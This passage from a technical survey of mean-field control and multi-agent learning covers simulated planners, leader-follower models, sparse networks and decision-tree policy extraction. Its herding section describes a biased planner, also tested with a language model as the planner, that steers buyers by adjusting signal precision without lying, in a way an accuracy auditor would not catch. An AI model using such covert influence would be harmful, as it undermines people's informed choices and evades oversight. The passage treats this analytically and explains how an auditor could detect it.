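where o_k are the inputs, such as current infections and vaccinations. The weights W are the same for all states, while b_ij is state i's own leaning towards level j. If the weight on infections is +1 for level 8 and −1 for level 2, then raising that input by one unit multiplies the odds of level 8 over level 2 by e², or about 7.4, whatever the other inputs are. A reader can therefore understand the effect of each input separately, which is rarely possible with a larger neural network.

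Most of the learned weights make sense. More infections push the states towards stricter levels, and more recoveries and vaccinations push them towards looser ones. But another weight strongly pushes the states to loosen restrictions simply because time has passed. In a late second wave, it would work against the weight on infections. Trott and colleagues suggest that a practitioner could make the policy rely less on the date, or not at all.

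In the simulation, federal welfare was 4.7 per cent higher under the learned policies than under the measures that governments actually took. The learned policies were stricter at first and relaxed sooner, and they led to considerably fewer deaths but higher average unemployment. Only 33 of the 51 state-level governments were better off by their own objectives, partly because the federal planner paid out $35 billion on average instead of the actual $630 billion. When the planner's objective gave health four times as much weight relative to the economy, the payments rose to $4.4 trillion. Changing the objective altered the policy far more than inspecting the states' weights would suggest.

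### Choosing how much people know

Some planners can change only information, not rewards. Carissimo and colleagues steered simulated drivers this way. In *Steering the Herd*, Arghal, He and colleagues (2025) study a planner that controls how reliable people's private information is when those people also learn from one another.

In their example, customers decide one after another whether to try a restaurant, which is either good or bad. Each customer sees all earlier choices and receives a private signal that is correct with probability q, its *precision*. The *public belief* b is the probability that the restaurant is good, given those choices. If q is at least as large as both b and 1 − b, the customer follows her signal. Otherwise she follows the crowd, and later customers learn nothing new from her choice.

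If b starts at 0.5 and every signal has precision 0.7, two good signals in a row are enough to start a herd. The first customer goes in and b rises to 0.7. The second goes in and b rises to 0.845. Since 0.845 is more than 0.7, the third customer goes in whatever her signal is, and so does everyone after her. When b starts at 0.5, the crowd settles on the wrong choice about 16 per cent of the time, however many customers there are.

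The planner can pay to change the precision of each customer's signal. An *altruistic* planner wants customers to choose correctly, and its best policy depends on the public belief:

- If the belief is close to 0 or 1, it spends nothing.
- If the belief is close to one half and a perfect signal isn't too expensive, it buys one.
- In between, it may choose the lowest precision at which the customer still follows her signal.

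With b at 0.845, the last option means raising the third customer's precision from 0.7 to 0.845. This does not benefit her, because she is wrong 15.5 per cent of the time either way. But her choice now reveals her signal, which helps later customers. A planner that considered only the current customer would never do this.

A *biased* planner, perhaps one paid by the restaurant, wants everyone to go in regardless of quality. When the public belief is unfavourable, the planner may pay for more precise signals, since only a convincing signal can change a customer's mind. When the belief is moderately favourable, it may reduce their precision. Suppose b is 0.65 and the usual precision is 0.7. A bad signal would lower the customer's belief to 0.44, and she would stay away. If the planner reduces the precision to 0.64, a bad signal lowers her belief only to 0.51, so she goes in whichever signal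 she gets. Later customers therefore learn nothing from her choice, the public belief stays at 0.65, and the planner can repeat this with each of them.

The planner in this model can't lie or leave out unfavourable signals. It knows no more than the customers do, and they can see the precision it chose. An auditor who checked each message for accuracy would find nothing wrong. Testing the system on good restaurants wouldn't reveal the bias either, because both planners want the same outcome in that case. The auditor would have to test bad restaurants and examine how precision changes with the public belief.

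Arghal and colleagues then used language models as the planner, the agents, and the writer of the private messages, with agents deciding whether to buy a car. The agents underreacted to messages that agreed with their beliefs and overreacted to messages that contradicted them, so it took a stronger public belief to start a herd. Even so, the language-model planner's choices were within 10 per cent of the theoretical optimum for most beliefs. In both the mathematical model and the language-model version, biased planners lowered buyers' welfare by 40 to 50 per cent compared with no planner when the car was bad.

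The theoretically optimal policy performed worse with language-model agents than with the perfectly rational agents it was designed for. The language-model planner reduced its spending gradually instead of stopping at a threshold. This suited agents that a surprising message could still sway. The experiments included no human buyers, so the size of the effect on people is unknown.

### Moving a crowd through one leader

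A planner may also control a few agents directly and rely on them to influence the rest. Zimper, Djurdjevac and colleagues (2026), in *Mean-field optimal control with stochastic leaders*, study a fixed number of leaders and a growing number of followers. The followers are exchangeable, so the model can represent them with a distribution, but it has to represent each leader individually.

Random events that affect a leader act like the common noise discussed earlier, so the planner's policy depends on the leader's current position and the current distribution of followers.

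Zimper and colleagues prove that an optimal policy exists for the infinite problem if the agents' states stay within a bounded region and the policies are sufficiently smooth. They also prove that if a sequence of optimal policies for ever larger populations converges, its limit is optimal for the infinite problem. This justifies solving the infinite problem, which is smaller because it has only one leader and one distribution. But the theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't show how many followers are enough for the approximation to be accurate.

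Their example has one leader and 99 followers, with opinions represented as points on a circle of length 1. Each follower moves towards others whose opinions are within 0.15 of its own, and towards the leader if the leader is that close. The leader tries to stay near all the followers without moving too fast. It chooses a new speed five times during the run, each time after observing where everyone is. Most followers gather in a single cluster by the end, whereas they stay in two clusters without a leader. When opinions fluctuate more, the single cluster has fewer followers and is more spread out.

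The leader in this example has a pull of strength 5, compared with 10 for all the followers combined, so it counts for as much as about 50 followers at the same distance. This weight stays the same as the population grows. The result shows what an already influential leader can do, but it doesn't imply that any small group, such as a hostile minority, could move a large population.

### A population model made of text

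All these planners need a model that predicts how agents will respond. A few equations are unlikely to be enough to predict what people write on social media. *MF-LLM* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses two language models instead. One writes a short summary of what the population has been saying and doing. The other uses that summary and one person's profile to write that person's next post. The first model then updates the summary with the new posts, and the cycle repeats.

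The summary serves as the population distribution and can describe what people have written. All simulated people run the same policy and differ only in their profiles. The computation for each step grows with the number of people posting, not with the number of pairs who might influence one another.

Mi and colleagues trained both models on data from Weibo, a Chinese social network. They trained the first model to keep only information that helps predict the next posts, and the second to make people's real posts more probable. Each simulation begins with real posts before the models take over.

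To test the results, Mi and colleagues had another language model classify real and simulated posts by features such as sentiment and stance. They then compared the two distributions using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when they are identical. The divergence was 0.51, which is 47 per cent lower than the 0.97 for a weak baseline, a model that saw only the profile and the topic. In a separate test, the full method scored 0.48, which is 36 per cent lower than the 0.75 for a stronger baseline, a model trained on the same kind of data but without the summary.

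Larger language models did worse. Without special training, the method scored 0.65 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.65 with GPT-4o-mini, whose simulated people tended to respond alike. A planner that tested a message on them would underestimate how much real people's reactions vary.

In one case, Mi and colleagues used a model to forecast the spread of a rumour. Starting from step 70, the model predicted a share of 0.645, and the actual share was 0.643. Forecasts that started earlier were less accurate, and small errors built up over long runs. The model also couldn't account for outside events, such as a sudden burst of reposts without comment, unless the researchers added them by hand.

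They also simulated attempts to stop the rumour. One intervention at step 34 slowed it for a while, but it rebounded. Adding a second at step 80 kept it down. Nobody tried either plan on real users, so the close match with past data doesn't show that these predictions are right. Data collected under old policies may not show how people will respond to a new one, a problem economists call the *Lucas critique*.

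### When the planner exploits its model

A planner that searches for the best policy in a simulator will tend to choose one whose value the simulator overestimates. Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good in reality, but the simulator's estimate of each one's value has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 per cent. The policy that looks best will appear about 3.2 per cent better than it is. With only ten policies, the overestimate would be about 1.5 per cent. A more thorough search can therefore make the predicted gain less reliable, which is a concern for the method of Zheng and colleagues, who describe it as comparing billions of economic designs.

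One answer is to let the simulated agents adapt, so that a policy can't succeed merely because nobody responds to it. The AI Economist accounted for tax avoidance this way. However, the agents can find only the loopholes that exist in their simulated world. They could shift income from one year to another, but they couldn't move abroad or hide their coins.

Another way to audit a learned policy is to change the simulator and see whether the policy still works. Trott and colleagues varied how strongly restrictions affected infections and unemployment. The learned policies kept their advantage over the real-world policies in most cases, but not when both effects differed greatly from the original estimates. This kind of test can't reveal something that is missing from every version. The pandemic objective counts each state's total output but not how it is divided among residents, so it doesn't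 account for the hardship of a household that loses its whole income. That omission may be one reason the planner learned to pay out so little.

Simple policies give the planner fewer ways to exploit such errors and make the errors easier for people to notice, as with the weight on elapsed time. Designers can also test a policy on a kind of agent they didn't use to develop it. When Arghal and colleagues applied the theoretical policy to language-model agents, its performance fell.

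None of these checks replaces observing the real population. Suppose the drivers in the toll example are only half as sensitive to tolls as the authority's model assumes. The toll of 1/2 then leaves 75 per cent of them on road A, and the average trip lasts about 0.81 instead of 0.75. An authority that counts cars can correct the error by gradually raising the toll to 1, even if it never learns why its model was wrong. This works because a slightly wrong toll does little harm and traffic responds quickly. A government that sets taxes or pandemic rules has fewer chances to experiment, and its mistakes do more harm.

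## What fails when agents differ

Most of the guarantees in the earlier sections assume that agents are exchangeable and that each agent's influence is negligible. This assumption can fail in four ways. Agents may need to do different jobs although they run the same policy. They may differ in what they can do, or in how many others they interact with. Or one agent may influence a fixed share of the population, however large the population becomes. Average behavior doesn't reveal these differences. For example, a road authority can learn how drivers behave on average by counting cars, but it won't learn that some drivers can't change route, or that one runs a navigation service that thousands of others follow.

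### The same policy for different jobs

Kuba and colleagues (2021) give a simple example in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. An even number of agents, n, each choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The team scores 1 if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the other way round. Every other combination scores 0.

Suppose all the agents run one policy, which chooses 1 with probability θ, and each agent makes its own random draw. Each of the two winning patterns needs n/2 agents to choose 1 and n/2 to choose 0, so the probability of success is

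2 × θ^(n/2) × (1 − θ)^(n/2)

The product θ(1 − θ) is largest at θ = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, so the team succeeds with probability at most 2/2^n. For ten agents, that is 2/1,024, or about 0.2 per cent. If someone tells the first five agents to choose 0 and the other five to choose 1, the team succeeds every time.

Under the shared policy, roughly half the agents choose each number, which is about the right proportion. If any five of the ten agents were allowed to choose 0, the same coin toss would succeed in 252 cases out of 1,024, or about 25 per cent. But the score depends on *which* agents choose 0, so the agents are not exchangeable, and the population distribution does not show which agent made which choice.

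Adding agents doesn't help, even if the team earns credit for each agent that matches a fixed pattern. Suppose the pattern has the first half of the agents choose 0 and the second half choose 1. If every agent chooses 1 with probability θ, agents in the first half match with probability 1 − θ and those in the second half with probability θ. On average, half of the agents match, whatever θ is and however many agents there are. Broadcasting a common random signal doesn't help either, because it could tell the agents which pattern to aim for but not which half they belong to.

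The usual fix is to give each agent its identity as an input. The rule "if your number is at most n/2, choose 0; otherwise choose 1" is still a single policy that every agent runs. But if a neural network has a separate input for each of 1,000 agents, it has to learn what each input means and loses much of the efficiency of sharing a policy. It also hasn't been trained to handle any agent added later.

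Roles add less overhead, because two roles need only one extra input and a new agent can take over an existing role. But somebody has to assign the roles and reassign them when agents fail. In the ten-agent example, a single wrong assignment lowers the probability of success from 1 to 0. An auditor therefore needs a record of which agent held which role, as well as the policy.

Sometimes an agent's ordinary observations already contain its role. For instance, robots carrying a beam can sense which end they are holding. If it doesn't matter which half of the agents choose 0, the agents can create the roles themselves. Each one broadcasts a random number, and the half with the lowest numbers choose 0. This works reliably, but every agent has to receive every other agent's number.

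### Agents that cannot move

In the two-server example, 60 per cent of the agents were on server A, and the planner moved a sixth of those to reach an even split. Now suppose that some of the agents on A can't move, perhaps because their data is stored there, and that the planner doesn't know this.

If stuck agents make up 20 per cent of the whole population, only 40 per cent of all agents are on server A and able to move. A sixth of those move, which is 6.7 per cent of the population, so A ends up with 53.3 per cent of the agents instead of 50. A planner that follows a timetable stops there, while one that follows the feedback policy observes the 53.3 per cent and sends out a new request.

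In general, let e = m − 0.5 be the surplus on A. The planner asks each agent on A to move with probability e/m, but only a share m − s of the population can respond. The surplus after one step is therefore

e′ = e − (m − s) × e/m = e × s/m

The table shows the percentage of agents on A under the feedback policy.

| Stuck on A | Start | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 10 steps | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
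| Nobody | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 per cent | 60 | 53.3 | 50.5 | 50.0 | 50 |
| 50 per cent | 60 | 58.3 | 56.3 | 53.3 | 50 |
| 55 per cent | 60 | 59.2 | 58.0 | 56.2 | 55 |

When fewer than half the agents are stuck, feedback corrects the error quickly even though the planner's model is wrong. With exactly half stuck, feedback still works but takes 45 steps to reduce the surplus to one percentage point. With more than half stuck, the population cannot reach the target. At 55 per cent, the planner ends up asking one agent in eleven to move at every step, and none of those agents can. The first few steps of the last two rows are similar, so a planner that observes only m may take a long time to detect that the target is impossible.

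Agents that respond too strongly cause a different problem. If they move with c times the requested probability, a surplus of e becomes (1 − c)e. It shrinks as long as c is between 0 and 2. With c = 3, it doubles in size and changes sign at each step, so the share on A goes from 60 per cent to 30 and then to 90. Soon all the agents are switching servers at every step.

Counting the movable agents separately fixes the problem. A planner given s = 0.2 asks a quarter of the movable agents on A to leave and reaches an even split in one step. So m alone no longer describes the state, because two populations with the same m can respond differently to the same request.

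The planner could try to estimate s from the response, but this is slow with a small population. With 100 agents, ten should move, give or take three. If 20 are stuck, about seven should move, give or take two, so a single step can't distinguish the two cases.

### A policy for each known class

Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much accuracy a planner loses when it counts several classes of agents separately. The N agents are divided into K classes, with N_k agents in class k, and agents in the same class have the same rewards and dynamics. One of their examples is a ride-hailing service, whose vehicles differ in capacity and whose drivers differ in how they search for passengers. The planner solves an infinite-population problem with a distribution for each class and applies the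 solution to the real agents.

The size of the error depends on how the classes affect one another:

- If agents respond to each class's numbers as a share of the whole population, the error is at most of order (1/N) × (√N_1 + … + √N_K).
- If agents respond to the distribution within each class, however small the class is, the error is at most of order 1/√N_1 + … + 1/√N_K.

Both bounds also contain a factor that grows with the square roots of the numbers of states and actions. For 10,000 agents, leaving out that factor and the constants, they give:

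| Classes | Agents respond to shares of the whole population | Agents respond to the distribution within each class |
|---|---|---|
| One class | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Two classes of 5,000 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 9,900 agents and 100 | 0.011 | 0.110 |
| 9,999 agents and 1 | 0.010 | 1.010 |
| 100 classes of 100 | 0.100 | 10 |

If 100 of 10,000 vehicles are tow trucks and the rest are private cars, random variation in where the tow trucks are has little effect on traffic because there are so few of them. But if the time needed to clear an accident depends on the share of tow trucks that are free, random variation in that share affects everyone. In that case, a class with a single agent gives an error of order 1, and adding more agents to the other class won't reduce it.

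Mondal and colleagues also consider agents that differ in class but respond only to population-wide totals. For these agents, the error is at most of the same order as in the middle column. All the results assume that rewards are bounded, that small changes in the distributions have proportionally small effects, and that only shares matter, not absolute numbers. A learning algorithm in the same paper comes within the error bound of the best policy, but the number of samples it needs grows with the inverse cube of the error, so halving the error takes eight times as many samples.

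*Mean-Field Systems with Heterogeneous Subteams* (Braun, Sanjari and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for an infinite population, a planner that can use every agent's full history and coordinate all their actions does no better than one that gives all the agents in a class the same policy. Under these policies, each agent acts independently, based on its own state and the predicted distribution of every class. The same policies come arbitrarily close to the best possible result for a finite population as it grows, but unlike the bounds above, this result doesn't limit the gap at any given population size.

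To apply the theorem, a planner has to know a good deal:

- It must know how many classes there are and which one each agent belongs to.
- It must know each class's dynamics and costs, which have to be continuous, with compact sets of states and actions.
- The random shocks must be independent between agents, and identically distributed within a class.
- Each class must keep a positive share of the population as the total grows. A fleet can have 10 per cent vans at every size, but ten specialists who remain ten while the fleet grows to a million are not covered.

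Kuba and colleagues' task becomes easy with two classes, since each half of the agents has its own policy, but someone must first assign each agent to a class.

### Classes that are only approximate

Real agents rarely fall into a few identical types. In *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, Cont and Hu (2025) consider firms that make the same product but differ in five costs, including labour, raw materials and storage. The planner or analyst has to sort the firms into groups and treat the members of each group as identical.

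Dividing a population into more groups makes the agents within each group more alike, but leaves fewer of them to average out chance. Suppose N = 1,000 agents differ in a single trait, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and are divided into K groups of equal width. Ignoring constants, the error from the finite population is about √(K/N), as in the middle column above. If the planner treats every agent as if it were at the middle of its group, the planner misjudges an agent's trait by at most 1/(2K).

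| Groups | Finite-population error | Largest difference within a group | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.005 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.0005 | 1.00 |

In this example, ten groups give the smallest total error. The best number of groups grows like the cube root of N, the number of agents, and the total error shrinks only like 1/N^(1/3). Halving the error takes eight times as many agents, compared with four times as many when all agents are identical.

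Cont and Hu prove a bound with the same two parts for games that last a fixed number of steps. It limits how much players could gain, on average, by abandoning their group's policy. Choosing the groups then becomes an optimisation problem. For large populations, this problem is closely related to *K-means clustering*, a standard method that sorts points into groups so that each point is close to its group's centre.

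Differences in rewards enter the bound through a kind of average, so a few unusual agents add little. But the bound depends on the largest difference in dynamics, so it includes the full effect of even a single agent that can't move when the rest of its group can. The bound covers only the average gain from deviating, so an unusual agent may still have a strong reason to deviate. A planner with a common objective also has to choose between large groups and groups of similar agents, but the theorem is about games and doesn't bound the planner's loss.

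### Why averages mislead in sparse networks

Even agents of the same type can face very different surroundings if each interacts only with its neighbours in a network. Suppose a random 10 per cent of the computers in a network carry a virus. If a computer has 1,000 neighbours, close to 10 per cent of them will be infected, typically within one percentage point. If it has two neighbours, the probability is 81 per cent that neither is infected, 18 per cent that one is and 1 per cent that both are.

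A model based on the average can fail when agents respond to thresholds. If each computer switches on its protection when at least half of its neighbours are infected, 19 per cent of the computers with two neighbours will do so, but the model predicts that none will. The error doesn't shrink as the network grows, because those computers still have only two neighbours.

A second error arises because neighbours are not a random sample of the population. Suppose 90 per cent of computers have one connection each and the other 10 per cent, the hubs, have 11. Among every 100 computers, the ordinary ones have 90 connection ends in total and the hubs have 110, so hubs are at 55 per cent of the ends. If only the hubs are infected, 10 per cent of the population is infected, but a randomly chosen connection end is at an infected computer 55 per cent of the time.

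In many real networks, most agents have few connections, but a few hubs have very many. Researchers often describe these networks with a *power law*, in which the share of agents with k neighbours is proportional to k^(−γ). For γ = 2.5, the average agent has about two neighbours and 96 per cent have five or fewer. But the remaining 4 per cent have about a third of all the connections, so a planner can't leave them out.

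### From graphons to sparse models

The first mean-field models of networks used *graphons*, which are functions W(x, y) that give the probability of a connection between two agents at positions x and y on a scale from 0 to 1. The positions can represent anything that affects who connects to whom, such as location or popularity. If W is 0.01 everywhere, each agent has about ten neighbours in a population of 1,000 and about 10,000 in a population of a million. With so many neighbours, random differences average out, and each agent interacts with a predictable mixture of others.

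A person or a computer in a real network usually doesn't gain neighbours in proportion to the population. *Learning Sparse Graphon Mean Field Games* (Fabian, Cui and Koeppl, 2023) therefore uses *Lp graphons*, which let the probability of a connection fall as the population grows. These models can represent some networks with hubs, but the average number of neighbours must still grow without limit.

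A year later, *Learning Mean Field Games on Sparse Graphs* (Fabian, Cui and Koeppl, 2024) used *graphexes*, which divide the network into a densely connected core and a sparse periphery. Agents in the periphery have few neighbours, nearly all of them in the core, and each agent's mixture of neighbours stays random. This is more realistic for most agents, but the average number of neighbours in the whole network again grows without limit because of the core. Neither model covers power laws with γ above 2, where the average stays finite.

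### Tracking agents by number of neighbours

Fabian, Cui and Koeppl (2025), in *Learning Mean Field Control on Sparse Graphs*, cover that case by keeping a separate distribution for each number of neighbours. They assume that the mix of neighbourhoods stabilises as the network grows, rather than that every agent's neighbourhood grows with it. For example, in a large enough network, the share of agents with two neighbours, one of which has five neighbours, hardly changes when more agents join.

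For any fixed set of policies, the distributions in the finite network provably approach those in the infinite model as the network grows. If one policy on a planner's finite list of candidates is strictly best in the infinite model, it is also best in every large enough network. This result doesn't include a convergence rate, so it doesn't establish how large the network must be.

The exact infinite model is too complicated to compute. An infection can travel one connection further at each step, so predicting an agent's state after t steps requires knowing everything within t connections of it. The number of such neighbourhoods can grow exponentially with the number of neighbours. The practical version therefore simplifies in four steps:

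1. Choose a threshold, k*. Keep one distribution for each number of neighbours from 1 to k*, and a single one for all agents with more.
2. Work out a typical neighbour's state by weighting each group by its number of connections, as in the example with hubs.
3. Assume that agents above the threshold see exactly this average.
4. Give an agent with k neighbours k independent draws from it.

For instance, if 20 per cent of typical neighbours are infected, the probability that an agent with three neighbours has no infected neighbour is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. The planner's state is then the list of k* + 1 distributions, and its action is a policy for each group. The theorems above apply to the exact model, so the evidence for the simplified model comes from experiments.

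Fabian and colleagues compared its predictions with simulations on eight real networks. The error is the average share of agents that a model puts in the wrong state. An error of 24 per cent could mean predicting that 54 per cent are infected when 30 per cent are. The table gives some of the results, in per cent. CAIDA is a map of about 26,000 linked parts of the internet. In the colour problem, agents try to reach a target mix of colours while differing from their neighbours.

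| Problem and network | Lp graphon | Graphex | By number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection, CAIDA | 24.0 | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| Infection, Yahoo | 10.1 | 9.3 | 3.6 |
| Rumour, CAIDA | 20.0 | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| Rumour, Enron | 20.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Colours, CAIDA | 38.7 | 11.3 | 0.7 |

The new model had the lowest error of the three on every network and problem, although its lead over the graphex model was sometimes small, as with rumours on the Enron network. A more detailed version also tracks how the states of an agent and its neighbours change together. It reduced the error for infection on CAIDA to 1.75 per cent, but was too slow to run on the rumour and colour problems.

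Accurate predictions didn't always lead to the best policies. Fabian and colleagues trained policies on artificial networks in two ways, once with the simplified infinite model and once by letting the agents interact on the network itself. They compared both with agents that learn independently. Every method had 24 hours on 96 processors. Higher scores are better:

| Problem | Agents | Independent learning | Trained on the infinite model | Trained on the network |
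|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection with immunity | 167 | −7.45 | −7.84 | −6.99 |
| Infection with immunity | 406 | −7.18 | −7.42 | −6.55 |
| Infection with immunity | 1,598 | −7.73 | −7.42 | −6.32 |
| Rumour | 406 | 0.16 | 1.33 | 0.19 |
| Rumour | 1,598 | 0.12 | 1.33 | 0.17 |

On the two smaller networks, independent learning beat the policy trained on the infinite model when agents became immune after an infection. Training on the network itself worked better there, presumably because it avoids the approximation. But on the rumour problem with 1,598 agents, training on the network barely improved on independent learning, while training on the infinite model did far better. At least one of the two new methods won in every case, but a designer wouldn't have known in advance which one to use.

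Agents also have to know how many neighbours they have, a number that may change when connections fail. To save computation, the policies in these experiments used only an agent's own state and its group. A computer with two neighbours therefore acted the same way whether both were infected or neither was.

### Using the whole neighbourhood

*Mean-Field Control on Sparse Graphs* (Schmidt and Cui, 2026) removes that restriction. It replaces the distribution of states with a distribution of neighbourhoods, where each neighbourhood records how its agents are connected and what state each is in. When each agent's reward and dynamics depend only on its own state, the distribution of neighbourhoods reduces to the ordinary population distribution.

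In their main theorem, Schmidt and Cui prove that when T − t steps remain, an agent's best policy depends only on the neighbourhood within T − t connections. With three steps left, for example, an event four connections away can't reach the agent in time to affect it. They also show that using a smaller radius, k, reduces performance by at most an amount of order λ^k, provided the agents don't influence one another too strongly. Since λ depends on the largest number of neighbours that any agent has, the guarantee is likely to be weak for networks with very large hubs.

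The policy is a *graph neural network*. It starts with a list of numbers describing each agent's state, and updates each list by combining it with those of the agent's neighbours. After k rounds of updates, an agent's list contains information from agents up to k connections away. The network averages all the agents' lists to summarise the population, and uses that summary to set a local policy that every agent runs on its own neighbourhood.

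Two experiments compare the graph neural network with the older method, which groups agents by number of neighbours. In one, agents on a grid can vaccinate themselves against a harmful infection. Nearly all of them have the same number of neighbours, so the older method doesn't distinguish agents near an outbreak from those far away. Here it tends to vaccinate everyone, whereas the graph neural network vaccinates selectively and achieves a lower loss.

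The other experiment uses 60 agents in 20 separate triangles. Five agents are infected at the start, either concentrated in a few triangles or spread over many. The team incurs a penalty if too many triangles end up with more than one infection, so it should do nothing if the infections are concentrated and contain them if they are spread out. The graph neural network learned to tell the two situations apart, but the older method has to choose one compromise for both because the number of infections is the same and every agent has two neighbours.

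Schmidt and Cui designed these tests to expose a weakness, and they acknowledge that the older method is already very effective in many settings with millions of agents. The new method also must handle a much larger state, which can make its gradient estimates noisier. A standard graph neural network also can't distinguish every structure. If all the agents are in the same state, it can't distinguish two separate triangles from a ring of six, because every agent has two neighbours who also have two neighbours. Yet an infection that starts in one triangle can reach only three agents, while one that starts in the ring can reach all six.

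### One agent that many others follow

So far, every agent's influence has shrunk as the population grew. Suppose instead that one agent publishes its choice of server at each step, picking A or B at random, and that 20 per cent of the population follows it. The other agents toss a coin. When the leader picks A, the share on A is

m = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

When it picks B, the share is 0.4. This is true with 100 agents and with a million, apart from small random error among the coin tossers. Averaged over many steps, m is one half, but the population is rarely split evenly. A model that tracks only the average therefore predicts almost no penalty for imbalance, while the true penalty, (m − 0.5)², is about 0.01 at every step.

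The leader's choice acts as common noise because its followers all copy the same random draw. The ordinary model fails when the number of followers grows in proportion to the population. If the leader always had 20 followers, its influence would fall from 20 per cent among 100 agents to 0.2 per cent among 10,000, and the ordinary model would work.

Models with *major players* treat such an agent individually. The planner's state becomes a pair, (z, m), where z is the major player's state and m is the distribution of everyone else. The Bellman equation averages over what the major player might do next, and the policy for the ordinary agents takes z as an input. In the example, if the planner sees the leader's choice in time, it can have the other agents pick A with probability 0.375 when the leader picks A and 0.625 when it picks B:

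0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5 and 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5

The population is then evenly split at every step, apart from the usual finite-population error. But if more than half the population follows the leader, no policy for the rest can produce an even split, just as none could when most agents were stuck on server A.

Observing the leader is most valuable when its choice changes often. If the leader always picked A, the planner could correct the imbalance by observing m alone. If the leader picks at random at each step, the planner cannot use the last step's m to predict the next choice, and needs to know that choice before the other agents act.

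Fabian and colleagues (2023) list games with major and minor agents among the established extensions of mean-field games. A minor agent can still take the population's path as given, but the major agent can't, because its own actions change that path. The leader in Zimper and colleagues' control problem is a major agent in this sense.

Each additional major player multiplies the number of joint states. Ten major players with three states each have 3^10, or 59,049, joint states, and the planner needs a good rule for every population distribution in each one. The approach is therefore practical only when there are few major players.

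The planner also has to know which agents are influential. That is easy for a market leader or a central server, but nobody had planned for the coordinators that emerged among OpenAI's agents in July 2026. One way to look for influential agents is to change a single agent's action in simulations of different sizes. If the effect on the population is one percentage point with 100 agents and 0.01 points with 10,000, the agent's influence is shrinking as it should. If the effect is still one point, the model has to represent that agent separately. Testing 10,000 agents this way takes 10,000 comparisons, and it would miss two agents that are influential only when they act together. Testing every pair would take about 50 million comparisons.

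## Turning a learned policy into rules people can read

A neural network like Schmidt and Cui's can take an agent's whole neighbourhood into account, but nobody can tell what it will do by reading its parameters. Some learned policies, such as the two-number law for the heat pumps and the log-linear pandemic policies, avoid this problem because their form is simple from the start. *Policy extraction* is an attempt to make other policies readable after training by fitting a simpler rule to the trained network's behaviour.

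The extracted rule can either replace the network or explain it. A replacement has to work well, whether or not it acts like the network. But a rule meant to explain the network has to match its behavior, including its mistakes, because the network still controls the agents.

### Fitting a decision tree to a network

A *decision tree* is a sequence of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. A tree for a heater might test whether the room is below 18 degrees, then whether the price of electricity is above a certain level. Each end point is a *leaf*, and the tree's *depth* is the largest number of tests needed to reach a leaf. A tree of depth 4 has at most 16 leaves.

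The obvious way to build a tree is to run the network, record its action in each state and fit a tree to the record. But the tree will make some mistakes that the network doesn't, and these lead to states that the record doesn't cover. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, address this with an algorithm called VIPER, which works in rounds:

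1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. In the first round this is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Label each state with the action that the network would take there.
3. Add these states to the earlier ones, and draw a training sample in which states where a wrong action is costly appear more often.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample and start the next round.

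At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best in testing.

The weight of a state s in step 3 is

V(s) − minimum over actions a of Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward from taking action a and then following the network, and V(s) is the total from following the network throughout. If the worst action loses 1 point in each of 99 states and 50 points in one other state, that state makes up about a third of the sample.

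Bastani and colleagues show why counting how often a rule disagrees with the network is not enough to judge the rule. In a version of their example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. A side door near the left end gives a reward of 30, the right end gives 29.5, and the left end gives nothing. The network goes left and takes the door. The rule "always go left" differs from the network only at the door, but it misses the door and gets no reward, while "always go right" gets 29.5 despite disagreeing with the network at almost every step.

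"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" proves that the total reward a decision tree loses relative to the network it imitates is exactly the sum of the reward lost to each wrong action along the tree's own path. The paper's performance guarantee covers only policies that an algorithm can fit by minimising a convex function, which excludes decision trees. VIPER, the paper's method for training trees, is a practical adaptation without that guarantee.

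The weighting makes the trees much smaller. In the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) to play perfectly, while the same procedure without the weights needed 7,967.

### What the trees made provable

A decision tree divides the possible states into regions and assigns each region one action or one simple formula. If the system's dynamics are also simple, a standard solver can check whether the policy can ever fail.

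Bastani and colleagues did this for a toy version of Pong, in which a paddle has to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The network and a 31-node tree both scored perfectly in testing, but the solver found that the tree can miss when the ball starts near the edge and the paddle wavers. After the researchers either added one test to the tree or made the paddle slightly longer, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The proof assumes that the ball starts in the upper half of the screen with a minimum vertical speed. It shows that the ball always comes back up within a fixed number of steps, after which the same argument applies.

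The other results are narrower:

- *Balancing a pole on a moving cart.* A tree with a single test and two actions scored perfectly. The solver proved that the pole stays up for the first ten time steps, using a linear approximation of the physics.
- *Returning the pole to rest.* Neither the original network nor its tree did this reliably, although both had perfect scores. The researchers had to extract a tree from a different controller, and proved that it works when the cart and pole start very close to the resting position.
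- *The real Pong game.* The researchers had no model of the game's dynamics, so they couldn't prove that the tree wins. They checked instead how far the inputs could change without changing the action, at five randomly chosen states. This took under three seconds per state. For a comparable network, four of the states took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes, and the fifth was unfinished after an hour.

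All of these policies control a single agent.

### Trees that don't work together

The simplest way to extend VIPER to several agents is to run it once for each agent. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call this method IVIPER in *MAVIPER*. While IVIPER fits one agent's tree, all the other agents still use their networks.

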